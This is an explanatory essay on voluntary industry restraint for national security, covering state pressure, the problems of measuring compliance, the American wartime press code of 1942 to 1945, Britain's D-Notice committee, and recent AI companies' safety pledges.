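# Voluntary industry restraint in the name of national security and its track record

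## What voluntary restraint means and what can stand behind it

Voluntary restraint means holding back publication, research, sales or release when no law in force requires it. In matters of national security, the people who hold back are usually editors, scientists or company managers. They withhold things an enemy or a criminal could use, such as the sailing date of a troopship, a measurement from a nuclear laboratory, a method for making a virus more contagious, or an AI model that is good at breaking into computers. Governments often ask for restraint instead of ordering it because passing a law takes time, courts may strike down censorship, and officials do not always know a new field well enough to write a sensible rule. Some people hold back because they agree about the danger, others because they expect worse consequences if they refuse, and many probably could not say which reason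 was theirs.

During the Second World War, American editors voluntarily followed a censorship code. Cryptographers later sent papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, for prior review, which means showing material to an official or committee before publishing it. Biologists have declared moratoriums, which are agreed pauses in a kind of research. Since 2023 the frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have made safety pledges to governments and kept some models from general release. A scheme is an agreement by several private actors to the same restraint. A holdout is an actor that could do the restrained activity but does not join the scheme. A breach occurs when a participant breaks the terms it accepted.

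### Degrees of voluntariness

The word "voluntary" leaves open how free the choice was. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) counted an agreement as voluntary so long as nobody compelled firms to join, even if their decision brought rewards or penalties. Much of the systematic work on such arrangements comes from environmental policy. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) sorted them by how far the state took part: commitments that firms wrote for themselves, standards that a public body wrote and firms could choose to adopt, and agreements that the two sides negotiated. In security cases, the consequences of refusing matter more than who wrote the terms, and sorting by the severity of those consequences gives four degrees.

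Restraint is most voluntary when people impose it on themselves. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission, before any government had asked them to.

Companies may also restrain themselves at the state's request. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order disclaims any intent to create a licensing or preclearance regime. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, described the arrangement as "voluntary in form" and pointed to the formal processes around it, including classified benchmarks administered by the NSA and a review window managed by the government.

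A request is no longer just a request when companies can see a background threat, meaning a law, penalty or loss of business that officials could impose if voluntary restraint fails. Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet companies at a 2017 hearing to "do something about it, or we will," as quoted in *Ruling by bullying* by the legal scholar Álvarez Ugarte (2026). In 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies accepted a White House accord on AI audits and oversight while, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the administration was weighing whether to turn it into binding regulation.

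A threat of regulation seems to achieve more when firms believe it. Börkey and Lévêque compared a German industry agreement on greenhouse gases with a Dutch agreement in the chemical industry. Both governments had threatened regulation during the talks. Critics called the German targets business as usual, while observers thought the Dutch ones fairly ambitious. Börkey and Lévêque cautiously suggest that the German government cared more about its firms' competitiveness after reunification. The Dutch government had just published a demanding national plan and would most likely have imposed the same targets on firms that did not join. Two agreements on different subjects are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

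Restraint is least voluntary when officials have effectively ordered it. From the late 1950s, a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It could not ban books, but a police officer usually visited the distributor afterwards to ask what he had done about the list. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026), the commission pressured intermediaries rather than the speakers themselves, without making explicit threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this violated the First Amendment and called it a "system of informal censorship" (quoted in Lakier, 2026). The commission targeted indecency, but officials can use the same technique in the name of national security.

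Participants' own labels are a poor guide to how voluntary an agreement is. German industry and government liked to call their agreements "self-obligations", as though business had acted alone. The political scientist Töller found that most of them came out of intense bargaining between the two, often under a more or less credible threat of intervention. Even the participants may be unsure how much choice they have. It can be hard to tell whether a request carries an implicit "or else", according to a US Senate Commerce Committee document on "jawboning", the American word for officials pressuring private parties by talk.

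Álvarez Ugarte goes further and treats the line between persuasion and coercion as artificial. Under his definition, officials with regulatory power make a threat whenever they say or imply that they want someone to change their conduct, because that power is always in the background. This definition is too broad for comparing cases, since nearly every official request would count as a threat, though it may accurately describe how a request feels to the company receiving it. A more neutral term for the same conduct is state pressure, meaning anything officials do, short of a binding order, to make a private actor hold back. What happened to those who refused, or what they had good reason to expect, helps show how heavy the pressure was.

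### The powers behind a request

An official's request carries more weight when the official also controls something the other side needs or fears. Six kinds of this power recur in security cases.

Secrecy and espionage law is the most direct of them. The US Espionage Act of 1917 allows prosecutors to charge people who disclose national defence information without authority, and it has no exemption for journalists. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it.

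Export controls let officials require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical data abroad. American rules can also treat sharing such data with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so they matter to university laboratories as well as manufacturers.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government may issue a secrecy order that withholds a patent and bars the inventor from revealing the invention until officials lift the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Few applications are affected. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 of the 600,000 filed each year, although the patent office reported 121 new orders for 2016.

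Broadcasters need a licence to operate, so even a very soft request from the regulator who renews it can change what they do. In the 1970s Richard Wiley, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked American television networks to set aside a "Family Hour" suitable for children. The networks swiftly complied, though he later testified that he had only been offering "some thoughts". In March 2026 a later chairman, Brendan Carr, was blunter, telling broadcasters whose news coverage he considered distorted that they could "correct course before their license renewals come up" (Fortune, 2026). A licence holder can challenge the regulator in court, at some expense. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that a federal judge stopped the FCC's early review of ABC's licences but declined to bar informal threats in general.

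Research funding gives officials leverage over scientists. Public agencies pay for much of the work in physics, cryptography and biology, and they can attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it.

Government contracts do the same for companies. According to the National Law Review (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic 72 hours in February 2026 to remove safeguards on military use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract and be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the threat three days later. The state was pressing a company to give up a restraint, so this power can be used against restraint as well as to support it.

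Officials may back a request on one subject with a threat on another. Two former Facebook employees, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall meetings in which an official pushed for an outcome on one issue and, if the company resisted, might threaten to punish it in some other way. A list of the laws that apply to the restrained activity will therefore understate what a company could lose by refusing.

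### Why the record is hard to measure

An inspector can measure the pollution in the air or river when a factory breaks an agreement to limit it, but an editor who drops a story leaves no such evidence. If the secret holds, outsiders may never learn that it existed, so the known history of voluntary restraint over-represents cases in which somebody talked.

Voluntary restraint is hard to measure, and often there is not even a count of cases. Even patent secrecy, a compulsory system with official paperwork, is only partly visible from outside. Through freedom of information requests, the Federation of American Scientists could report 5,792 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2018, up from 4,942 twelve years earlier. But the government has not released the criteria it applies, so nobody outside knows the system's real scope. The Federation remarked of the 108 new orders in 2006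 that nobody could ascertain what inventions they covered, "which is the whole point".

State pressure is about as hard to see as the restraint it produces. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 that a federal court described in a lawsuit over the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. Of these, 51 were emails, 14 were meetings and two were telephone calls, so nearly three quarters took place out of public view. They came to light only because litigation forced the parties to hand over records, which rarely happens. Even with those records, it remained unclear whether the platforms would have deleted the posts without the pressure. The free speech group FIRE notes that the Supreme Court denied the plaintiffs standing to sue because the link between the pressure and their deleted posts was not clear enough.

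The same doubt inflates compliance figures, because an actor that never wished to publish counts as compliant even though the scheme didn't change its behaviour. Suppose a government asks 100 newspapers not to report a troop movement, and only ten of them know about it. If four of the ten print the story, the scheme can claim 96 percent compliance, but the rate among the ten that knew is 60 percent. The second figure is the useful one, but calculating it requires knowing which papers had the story, and the six that held it back have not disclosed that they had it.

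Environmental researchers use the term "no regrets" measures for pollution cuts that save a firm money and that it would have reason to make without any agreement. Börkey and Lévêque suspected that many industry pledges consisted of little else. A company can just as easily keep a security pledge if it promises not to sell a product for which it has no buyer.

Counting only what companies disclose introduces a different error. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against the eight commitments of 2023, using publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83.3 percent. On the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had weak security, while others may have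 had decent security but kept the details private. Because the score cannot distinguish between these cases, it is fair evidence that the public had little basis for trusting the promise, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke it.

Secrets that were kept are missing from the record, which makes restraint look worse than it was. Undetected breaches and compliance that required no sacrifice make it look better, and these errors do not cancel out neatly. Archives, memoirs and court files correct some of this decades later, so the evidence is better for the wartime cases than for those of 2026. A raw success rate across cases would mean very little. It is more useful to ask under what conditions each restraint held or broke.

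### Five questions for every case

How long restraint must last depends on what is being withheld. A ship's sailing date needs to stay secret for only a few days, while a scientific method stays useful for years, during which someone else may find it. The terms also need to be plain enough for participants to know when they have broken them. Bryden et al. (2012), reviewing research on voluntary agreements, recommend ambitious and clearly defined targets.

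The number of actors who could break the restraint matters more for secrets than for most things that governments ask of industry. The air gets cleaner if nine of ten factories cut their emissions, but a method doesn't stay secret if one of ten laboratories publishes it. The risk adds up even when each person is reliable. If twenty editors each have a 95 percent chance of holding a story and decide independently, the chance that all of them hold it is only about 36 percent. The count has to include those who never agreed to the restraint, such as holdouts and foreigners.

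Voluntary schemes also differ in how much participants give up. A scientist may lose credit for a discovery, a newspaper its scoop, a company its sales. If participants give up little, success is weak evidence that the scheme itself is strong. German industry beat its targets for phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but Börkey and Lévêque note that substitutes were available at the same price and that consumers were pressing for the change. Each participant is tempted to leave the restraint to others when it stands to lose a lot.

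Some breaches of voluntary restraint are easier to see than others. Everyone can see a published newspaper story, including the editors who held back and lost out by doing so. A private sale, an unscreened order or a skipped safety test may be visible only to the firm concerned. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the only accountability mechanism for AI pledges is companies' reports about themselves, with no outside verification. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1984, offers a comparison. From 1993, teams of four assessed Canadian plants, with two members from outside the industry. French firms reported on themselves, and monitoring data suggested that the programme had little effect there. However, Canadian firms had also faced public anger and the prospect of new laws after a series of chemical accidents, and French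 firms had not, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to inspection alone.

The last question is what the state could do if someone refuses. It might have a statute ready, a contract to cancel, or no option beyond asking again, and it may have no authority over a holdout that works abroad. Bryden et al. observe that some of the most effective voluntary agreements are the less voluntary ones, which put non-participants at a real disadvantage and penalize non-compliance. This is awkward for anyone who values such restraint because it is freely chosen. The power to punish refusal also affects legitimacy, the degree to which participants and the public have good reason to accept a scheme as fair and accountable, because an official who can use that power privately may never have to justify the request to the public.

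## The American press code of 1942 to 1945

During the Second World War, the United States relied mainly on requests to keep military secrets out of its newspapers and off its radio stations. On December 19, 1941, twelve days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship and put Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press (AP), in charge. In *Secrets of Victory*, the standard history of the office, Michael Sweeney notes that Roosevelt's order gave Price "absolute discretion" over messages crossing the border but no guidelines about the news media at home. In a letter dated January 27, 1942, which the FBI (1942) later attached to a memorandum, Roosevelt directed Price to coordinate the voluntary efforts of press and radio to withhold military information.

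### Compulsion at the border, requests at home

Anyone who evaded the censorship of mail, cables and telephone calls crossing the border risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The censorship staff peaked at 14,462 in February 1943, according to *The War on Words* (McDaniel, 1972), and most of them read letters or monitored cables. Voluntary censorship of the press and broadcasting used less than one percent of the budget and personnel. At the end of 1942, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, sixteen people dealt with the press and another sixteen with broadcasting. They covered more than two thousand daily newspapers, eleven thousand weekly or semi-weekly papers and 925 radio stations.

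The compulsory side of censorship produced its own scandal in 1944, when the columnist Drew Pearson and a congressman, John Coffee, publicly quoted private letters between Vivien Kellems, a manufacturer who campaigned against tax withholding, and a German living in Argentina. The quotations came from censorship intercepts, which the office shared with other agencies. A Senate inquiry never established who had leaked them. McDaniel reports that Price, who once found stacks of intercepts in an unlocked State Department storeroom, cut the number he handed out.

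Price issued the Code of Wartime Practices for the domestic media on January 15, 1942, as a five-page pamphlet for newspapers and magazines and a seven-page one for radio. *Time* magazine counted 105 restricted subjects, including the weather, war production and the president's movements. Editors could still cover any of them if the information came from an "appropriate authority", which usually meant the department responsible for it. *Censorship code prevents news blackout despite curbs*, a newspaper's reprint of the code, includes the clause on troops, under which editors were to leave out a unit's location, strength and route unless officials had released them. They could still say where soldiers were training inside the United States.

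Editors who doubted whether a story was safe to print could telephone the office at any hour. Its staff gave an opinion or, if they were unsure, referred the story to the Army or Navy. Editors chose whether to seek this prior review and whether to take the advice. Sweeney found that during 1942 every journalist who consulted the Press Division before publication followed its requests. Price left other departments to judge their own secrets. When the Department of Agriculture called in his first days to ask whether it could release a crop report, he replied that officials there were better placed to know what would help the enemy.

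If a story had already run, the editor might get a letter. In March 1942 the *Kansas City Journal* published twenty stories about an imaginary Japanese air raid on the city. Price's assistant director, John Sorrells, wrote to the publisher that for the price of one copy a saboteur could learn where the city stored food, built bombers and left its water and gas supply unguarded. He did not ask for a reply. Even Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, received what she called "a very stern letter" after describing the weather in her newspaper column. The office could also publicize an offence or ask the Justice Department to consider prosecution, but it could not fine anyone or stop a newspaper from printing. *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* (Summers, 1942) reprints a passage in which Sorrells called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement".

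### The Midway story

On June 7, 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known several days before the Battle of Midway how strong the approaching Japanese force was. A reader could infer that the Americans had broken a Japanese naval code, which was one of the most sensitive secrets of the war. The *Tribune*'s Washington bureau chief had not submitted the story to Price's office because he thought the press code allowed it.

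He was right about the wording. The clause on ships covered American, neutral and Allied vessels but not enemy ones. N. R. Howard, who ran the press side of the office, told the FBI that he had doubted at first whether the story broke the code. After reading the *Tribune*'s explanation, he considered it a borderline case and planned no action. War correspondents normally promised in writing to clear their stories with the military, but the Navy had obtained only a personal injury release from Stanley Johnston, who wrote this one.

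The government tried to prosecute anyway. In a memorandum posted by the National Security Archive, special prosecutor William D. Mitchell conceded that the code "literally" did not ban the article. He wanted a new paragraph saying that the code did not replace military censorship of correspondents. Price wrote to Attorney General Francis Biddle on June 20 that he thought this unnecessary, since correspondents already had to keep any promise they had made. Price had added enemy ships to the revised code. Another of Biddle's suggestions worried him more, because it might mean "crossing the bridge from voluntary to involuntary censorship".

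The grand jury refused to indict. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Navy officials had not testified because they feared revealing other secrets. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the case as the only time the government has tried to prosecute a major newspaper under the Espionage Act for publishing leaked classified information. The Japanese apparently did not notice the story, or at least did not change their code because of it. The story was the worst known disclosure of the war, yet it complied with the letter of the press code. The only lasting consequence for the press was that the list of restricted subjects grew longer.

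### Atomic research

Physicists had already stopped publishing their fission research when Price's office turned to the newspapers. On June 28, 1943, it asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting "or any of their equivalents" (text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum). The request also named several other chemical elements to disguise the importance of uranium. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the reason for this precaution, which is that officials give away part of a secret when they identify what they want kept secret. Price later said that similar requests had gone to some 20,000 news outlets.

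Hints still got out, some of them from officials. The Marshall Foundation (2023) cites a brigadier general, T. A. Frazier, who said that a weapon that "possibly might be one to end the war" was in secret production in east Tennessee. He also named the Clinton Engineer Works, the bomb project's plant at Oak Ridge. In March 1944 John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* described a "forbidden city" at Los Alamos, New Mexico, run by a "2nd Einstein", and guessed that its scientists were working on chemical weapons, new explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. The project's leaders were angry enough to consider having him drafted. That August, after a mistake in the clearance procedure, the Mutual radio network broadcast a report about a weapon involving atom splitting at Pasco, Washington. The office asked for every recording to be destroyed.

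Most of the outlets that stayed silent knew nothing about the bomb, so Pearson's case is a better test of the request. He made his living publishing official secrets and knew about the bomb many months before the first explosion, but he never reported it. The *New York Times* reporter William L. Laurence also kept quiet, but he had joined the project to write its history, which gave him a reason to wait that other reporters lacked.

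### Balloon bombs

From late 1944, Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons into the winds that cross the Pacific. In January 1945, the Office of Censorship asked the media not to report those that reached North America. The Japanese had few other ways of finding out where the balloons landed or whether they did any damage, so the military case for silence was fairly strong. But it also meant that people who might come across an unexploded bomb got no warning from the press.

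On May 5, 1945, Elsie Mitchell and five children on a church outing found a balloon in the woods near Bly, Oregon. Its bomb exploded and killed all six. Later that month the War and Navy Departments publicly disclosed the balloons and warned people to keep away from them. Japan had already stopped the launches in April. The lack of news may have contributed to that decision, but American bombing had also disrupted Japanese production, and the two factors are hard to separate.

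Weather reporting had raised a similar problem three years earlier. Military authorities feared that enemy submarines and aircraft could use American forecasts, so radio stations said nothing about current weather without approval. During a football game in Chicago, fog hid the field from the spectators, and the announcer described the play without mentioning the fog. In March 1942, when tornadoes killed hundreds of people, stations in Memphis could not discuss them. The office then changed the code to permit emergency bulletins, subject to its approval. In both cases officials had considered whether a report would help the enemy, but until people died they gave too little weight to the danger of withholding it.

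### The "only one" claim

Sweeney counts thousands of violations of the code by journalists who had not received it, had not read it or had misunderstood it. About half of the violations concerned the weather. Sweeney writes that no print journalist, and only one radio journalist, deliberately violated the code after learning of it and understanding its intent. Other writers omit these conditions. Defense Media Network, for example, states that only one radio journalist deliberately violated the code during the war, which is easy to misread as a claim that the code was almost never broken.

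Several famous breaches fall outside Sweeney's claim. The *Tribune* exploited a gap in the code's wording with its Midway story. In May 1945 Edward Kennedy of the AP reported the German surrender without clearance, but he was defying compulsory military censorship in Europe, which was separate from the code. In January 1942 the AP reported the torpedoing of a ship off New York after the Navy declared the news "impossible to confirm". The AP had confirmation from the Coast Guard, then part of the Navy, so it could argue that an appropriate authority had approved the story.

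Raper's article on Los Alamos is harder to excuse. If he knew of the June 1943 request and understood that it covered what he had seen, Sweeney's count is wrong. But the article's guesses suggest that Raper may not have known what he was describing.

Intent is difficult to judge from an office's files, especially when the office depended on editors' goodwill and had little to gain by accusing them of lying. George Creel, who ran voluntary press censorship in the First World War, once put the number of deliberate violations at "two or three", but on another occasion complained of "many bold and open breaches". Sweeney's claim, with his conditions, is probably close to the truth, but it measures open defiance among journalists who knew the rules and is of little use for judging how much information reached print.

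### Official failures and "volunteer firemen"

Time objected in January 1942 that the code banned virtually all war news the government had not approved. It warned that if Roosevelt's arms programme fell badly behind, the public might never learn of it unless officials admitted it. The magazine also thought editors were too eager to comply, since some publishers had asked Price to station censors in their offices so they could stop worrying. It argued that the real sacrifice fell on readers, who were left uninformed.

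Later events gave the critics some support. Time complained that the Navy took nine days after the news of the bombing of Dutch Harbor, Alaska, to admit that Japanese troops had landed in the Aleutian Islands. The Navy blamed bad weather. Price's office had specially asked news agencies to submit all stories about military operations in Alaska. Roosevelt also used the code for his own convenience. Its restriction on reporting presidential travel had an obvious security purpose, but he relied on it to keep his frequent weekend trips home out of the papers. Price wrote privately that the president had "greatly abused" the press's cooperation.

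Other agencies invoked wartime secrecy for matters that had little to do with the enemy. According to Time, the Defense Plant Corporation held up a *Tulsa Tribune* story on coal mining for five months. General Dwight Eisenhower asked reporters in the Mediterranean to suppress the news that his subordinate, General George Patton, had slapped a soldier in a military hospital, and they did. When Pearson prepared to broadcast the story in the United States, a staff member called Price at home for guidance. Price disliked the story, but it revealed no military secret, and he said he had no authority to stop it.

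According to a wartime news report reprinted in *America at war! (1941–)*, Price told editors that no agency, including his own, could give orders to newspapers and that "all we can do is request". In late 1943 he warned against "a miscellany of volunteer firemen", meaning officials who took it upon themselves to censor the press. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) said stations could appeal to the office if anyone else made an unreasonable request. The CIA's review of Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory* notes that Price also opposed a bill, modelled on Britain's Official Secrets Act, that would have let every department run its own censorship.

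This was a good answer to an officer who tried to bully a local editor, but a weaker one to Time's complaint, because the appropriate authority rule let the Navy decide when newspapers could report its losses, even when the story might embarrass it. The Pulitzer advisory board seems to have seen the problem mainly in the armed forces. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Byron Price* records that the board gave Price a special citation in 1944 for creating and running the codes, and in the same statement deplored the Army and Navy's handling of news at its source.

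### The Espionage Act and radio licences

Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Army's press chief, Brigadier General Alexander Surles, told Washington correspondents that the War Department was invoking the Espionage Act, according to Time's *The Press*. Mitchell (1942), in *Newspaper Article of June 7 about Naval Engagement near Midway*, notes that Congress had raised the act's maximum prison term from two years to ten in 1940. But the act applied only after publication, and Wellerstein explains that newspapers were rarely prosecuted because the First Amendment protected them and a trial would draw more attention to the secret than a quiet reprimand would. The *Tribune* case showed editors how hard it was to bring such a charge, even over a story about codebreaking. Sweeney's records do not show more defiance after the grand jury refused to indict, which suggests that fear of prison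 was not the main reason for compliance.

Some publishers had more to fear from the government than others. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that the government used the Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act to suppress about thirty publications, including by restricting their mailing. The best known was *Social Justice*, the magazine of the radio priest Charles Coughlin. Officials also pressured the Black press for supposedly lacking enthusiasm for the war. Losing cheap postal rates could ruin a small political paper. The editor of a large daily that supported the war and sold many copies on the street was freer to decline Price's requests.

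Radio stations were more exposed to government pressure, since the Federal Communications Commission could refuse to renew their licences and the president could seize them in an emergency. Many station managers had expected a government takeover after Pearl Harbor. In May 1942 Biddle advised Price, who had asked only about small radiotelegraph companies, that he could lawfully control every commercial station in the country. Price declined to do so, telling his advisory board that compulsory control would require a trained censor at each station on every eight-hour shift, and that the government might never give the stations back. The board kept Biddle's opinion secret, and Price called it a "club in the closet". Broadcasters knew about the licensing and emergency powers, but they did not know about the opinion, so it cannot explain why they obeyed.

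When Price wanted a German-language broadcaster with apparent Nazi sympathies off the air, he told the station's manager that the programme was against the national interest, and the manager gladly removed the man. But newspapers, which unlike broadcasters needed no licence, also followed the code. Licensing may explain why broadcasters accepted stricter rules than newspapers, particularly on weather, but it cannot explain why the press as a whole complied.

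Before Pearl Harbor, voluntary requests had worked less well. In April 1941 the damaged British battleship *Malaya* put into New York in full view of the city, and two newspapers reported it although Navy Secretary Frank Knox had asked them not to. That September the *Bainbridge Review*, a weekly near Seattle, reported on another British warship under a headline announcing that the paper had violated national censorship, and sent the Navy a copy. American entry into the war changed editors' view of the danger and also brought the Espionage Act's wartime provisions into force, so it is impossible to tell from the contrast which mattered more. At least some editors had withheld stories before either change. In December 1939, the *New York Herald Tribune* was withholding a story with the sailing date and troop numbers of a Canadian division. Large papers in Boston and New York had agreed among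 themselves to print nothing that might endanger Canadian lives.

Sweeney attributes much of the later compliance to fairness between competitors, since editors would give up a scoop if their rivals did too. Price applied the same code to border and inland stations partly so that neither group could win listeners from the other. A newspaper exposed as a violator risked losing readers, and its competitors had good reason to help expose it. Price estimated that dropping street interviews, which a spy might have used to send a coded message, cost stations tens of millions of dollars in advertising over the war. New war-related advertising more than made up for the loss.

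## Britain's D-Notice committee and its Australian copy

Since 1912, a committee of officials and editors has asked the British press to keep military secrets. Its requests became known as D-Notices, the D standing for defence. Unlike the American press code, which ended with the war, the British scheme continued in peacetime and still operates. It took its present name, the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Notice system, after a review in 2015. The scheme itself was secret until 1961, when Parliament first heard of it.

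### How an enquiry becomes a decision

According to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*, a senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the committee. Four other members represent government departments, and seventeen represent newspapers, broadcasters and book publishers. They meet twice a year and maintain five standing notices, which describe in general terms what the government wants kept out of print. The subjects include weapons, special forces, the intelligence agencies, sensitive sites, and people in sensitive jobs, according to Computer Weekly. Officials cannot issue a notice unless the media members agree.

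The notices have no legal force and do not apply to information that is already widely available. A secretary, usually a retired senior officer, tells journalists how a notice applies to a particular story. He can also send all editors a confidential letter about a specific event. He may advise only on national security, so the editor has to judge whether the public interest outweighs the risk. An editor can reject all or part of the advice without penalty under the scheme.

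In June 2025 activists from the group Palestine Action got into RAF Brize Norton, a military airfield. Investigative journalists then photographed the edges of other RAF airfields and found flimsy fences, or in places only vegetation. The secretary, Brigadier Geoffrey Dodds, advised them not to publish the weak spots or their locations, because this could help someone repeat the attack and families live inside the perimeters. The story ran, but the editor left out the airfields' names, their locations and the vulnerable sections of the images. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) record that the gaps were also visible on Google Earth. Readers still learned that the bases were badly protected, but an intruder would have had to search for the weak spots.

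Another enquiry that year came after the failure to prosecute two British men for spying for China had caused a public row. A journalist had written about how the intelligence agencies gathered their evidence, and Dodds advised against publishing any of the methods. He commented again on a second draft, and the journalist accepted the advice. It covered only the methods, but the article never appeared, apparently because not enough of a story remained without them.

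### What the committee counts

The DSMA Committee received 59 requests for advice between April and October 2025 (DSMA Committee, 2025) and 52 in the following six months (DSMA Committee, 2026). Of those 111 requests, 44 came from officials, 27 from members of the public and 40 from the media, which is less than one a week. In the year to May 2014 the committee recorded about 250 enquiries, though that count may have been broader. Members attribute the busiest periods to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of the 52 most recent requests, 14 were about how the system works.

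These figures do not include how often editors rejected the advice. Dodds told Australian officials at a briefing in November 2022 that 90 percent of the British media complied and that journalists published against advice "very rarely", according to Pearls and Irritations' *Lifting the secrecy around plans to censor journalists*, which draws on documents released under freedom of information law. The 90 percent probably makes the system look more effective than it was, since it includes outlets that had no secret to print.

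Two rejections of the committee secretary's advice are on record. The *Sunday Telegraph* named and pictured Danny Nightingale, an SAS sniper court-martialled over an illegal weapon, after the secretary had advised against it. The newspaper argued that publication was in the public interest and that Nightingale did not mind. The committee discussed whether its rule on naming people was too rigid but did not change it. The investigative website Declassified UK named a British lieutenant colonel who had drafted a crisis management document for Cameroon's government.

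According to the *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2013) of the Defence Press and Broadcasting Advisory Committee (DPBAC), as it was then called, members of the Newspaper Publishers Association had a duty to seek advice but not to accept it. A newspaper could therefore reject all the secretary's advice without breaching the code. The committee reported no breaches in the six months to May 2014, but this does not show that newspapers followed its advice.

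Some of the restraint is also hard to connect to an enemy. In 2024 a police marksman stood trial for the murder of Chris Kaba, whom he had shot in London, and the government put an army unit on standby in case other officers gave up their firearms duties in protest. Journalists who knew of the plan took advice and did not report it. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) give the reason as a fear of inflaming tensions. At the same meeting the chairman insisted that the committee should never block a story merely because it might embarrass the government. The Kaba advice may have passed that test, but it protected public order more than any military secret, and people had a fair interest in knowing that soldiers might replace armed police.

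Officials do not always trust the system either. One government department worried that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would show secret decontamination techniques, but it considered its concerns too sensitive to explain to the secretariat, so Dodds had no advice to give the producers. The footage turned out to have been on the internet for years, and Channel 4 broadcast the programme.

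### The cable-vetting story of 1967

On February 16, 1967, Chapman Pincher of the *Daily Express* heard that a van was collecting copies of private cables from London cable offices so that the authorities could inspect them. The Ministry of Defence press office told him the story was "ludicrous", according to the Lords debate in Hansard's *The D Notice System*. Pincher also telephoned Colonel Sammy Lohan, the committee's secretary, who saw no significance in the story as Pincher described it and replied that no D-Notice applied. Lohan never told any official that he had given this answer.

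Officials then decided that two notices did apply, one on intelligence methods and one on the interception of communications, and told Lohan to stop the story. Over lunch on Monday, February 20, he tried to talk Pincher out of publishing it. By his own account, Lohan also suggested putting the notices aside "so we can get on with the argument". Pincher promised to tell him what the editor decided.

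Hansard's *The D Notice System* records the Attorney-General's account of that evening to the Commons. The *Express* decided to publish shortly after six. Lohan spoke to Pincher at half past six, left thinking the question was still open, and at seven reassured the committee's chairman. By the time Lohan learned of the decision, at about 9:40, the Glasgow edition was already printing. He told the *Daily Mail*, which also had the story, that it could go ahead since the *Express* was publishing. At 12:45 a.m. the editor of the *Express* changed his mind and ordered the story removed. Five minutes later he heard that *The Times* and the *Mail* were running it, and he put it back. Each London newspaper published because the others were publishing, just as American editors had kept their wartime code partly because their rivals kept it.

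That afternoon Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the Commons that the article was "a clear breach of two D Notices". He later appointed three privy councillors, led by Lord Radcliffe, to investigate, and said that the government would rely on their judgment. They found that the notice on intelligence methods, read literally, seemed to cover the story, but that people working with the system had come to interpret it more narrowly, so it would be wrong to call the article a breach. They also rejected Wilson's complaint that the article was inaccurate. Lohan himself thought it "quite inadmissible" to claim a clear breach.

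Wilson published the Radcliffe report on June 13 together with a White Paper that rejected its main findings. In Hansard (1967), he warned that the system was "in danger of total collapse" after the incident. The government had a case, since officials had advised Wilson that the notices applied and Pincher had broken his promise to Lohan. But the *Express* had consulted the secretary, whose job was to interpret the notices, and received an answer, and the prime minister then publicly accused the paper. Editors had less reason to consult the secretary if ministers could overrule him after publication.

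Wilson then turned on Lohan and, according to the University of Warwick's *Britain's Watergate*, smeared him with fabricated accusations. By October a *Sunday Times* editorial, cited by The Spectator (1967), said confidence between editors and government departments was "in ruins". The *Express* tested the convention again that month by naming the heads of MI5 and MI6, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, because an American book was about to name them. Lohan's successor replied that the system had never stopped British newspapers from repeating what foreign publications had disclosed.

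The government also considered a kind of court of appeal for disputed notices. Anthony Barber, for the opposition, objected that a non-binding verdict would be useless and a binding one would make the scheme no longer voluntary. Ministers used a similar argument after the 2015 review. According to the DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?*, they refused to appoint an independent chair because this might turn an advisory committee into an arbitration body. Editors who disagree with the secretary therefore still have no one to appeal to, although they are free to ignore his advice.

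### The Guardian and the Snowden documents

In June 2013 *The Guardian* began publishing documents copied by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The newspaper did not consult the committee before its first story from the documents about GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its editor, Alan Rusbridger, had feared that sharing the details might lead to a court order blocking publication. The committee's vice-chairman, himself a journalist, said this fear was a misunderstanding, because the secretary keeps enquiries confidential.

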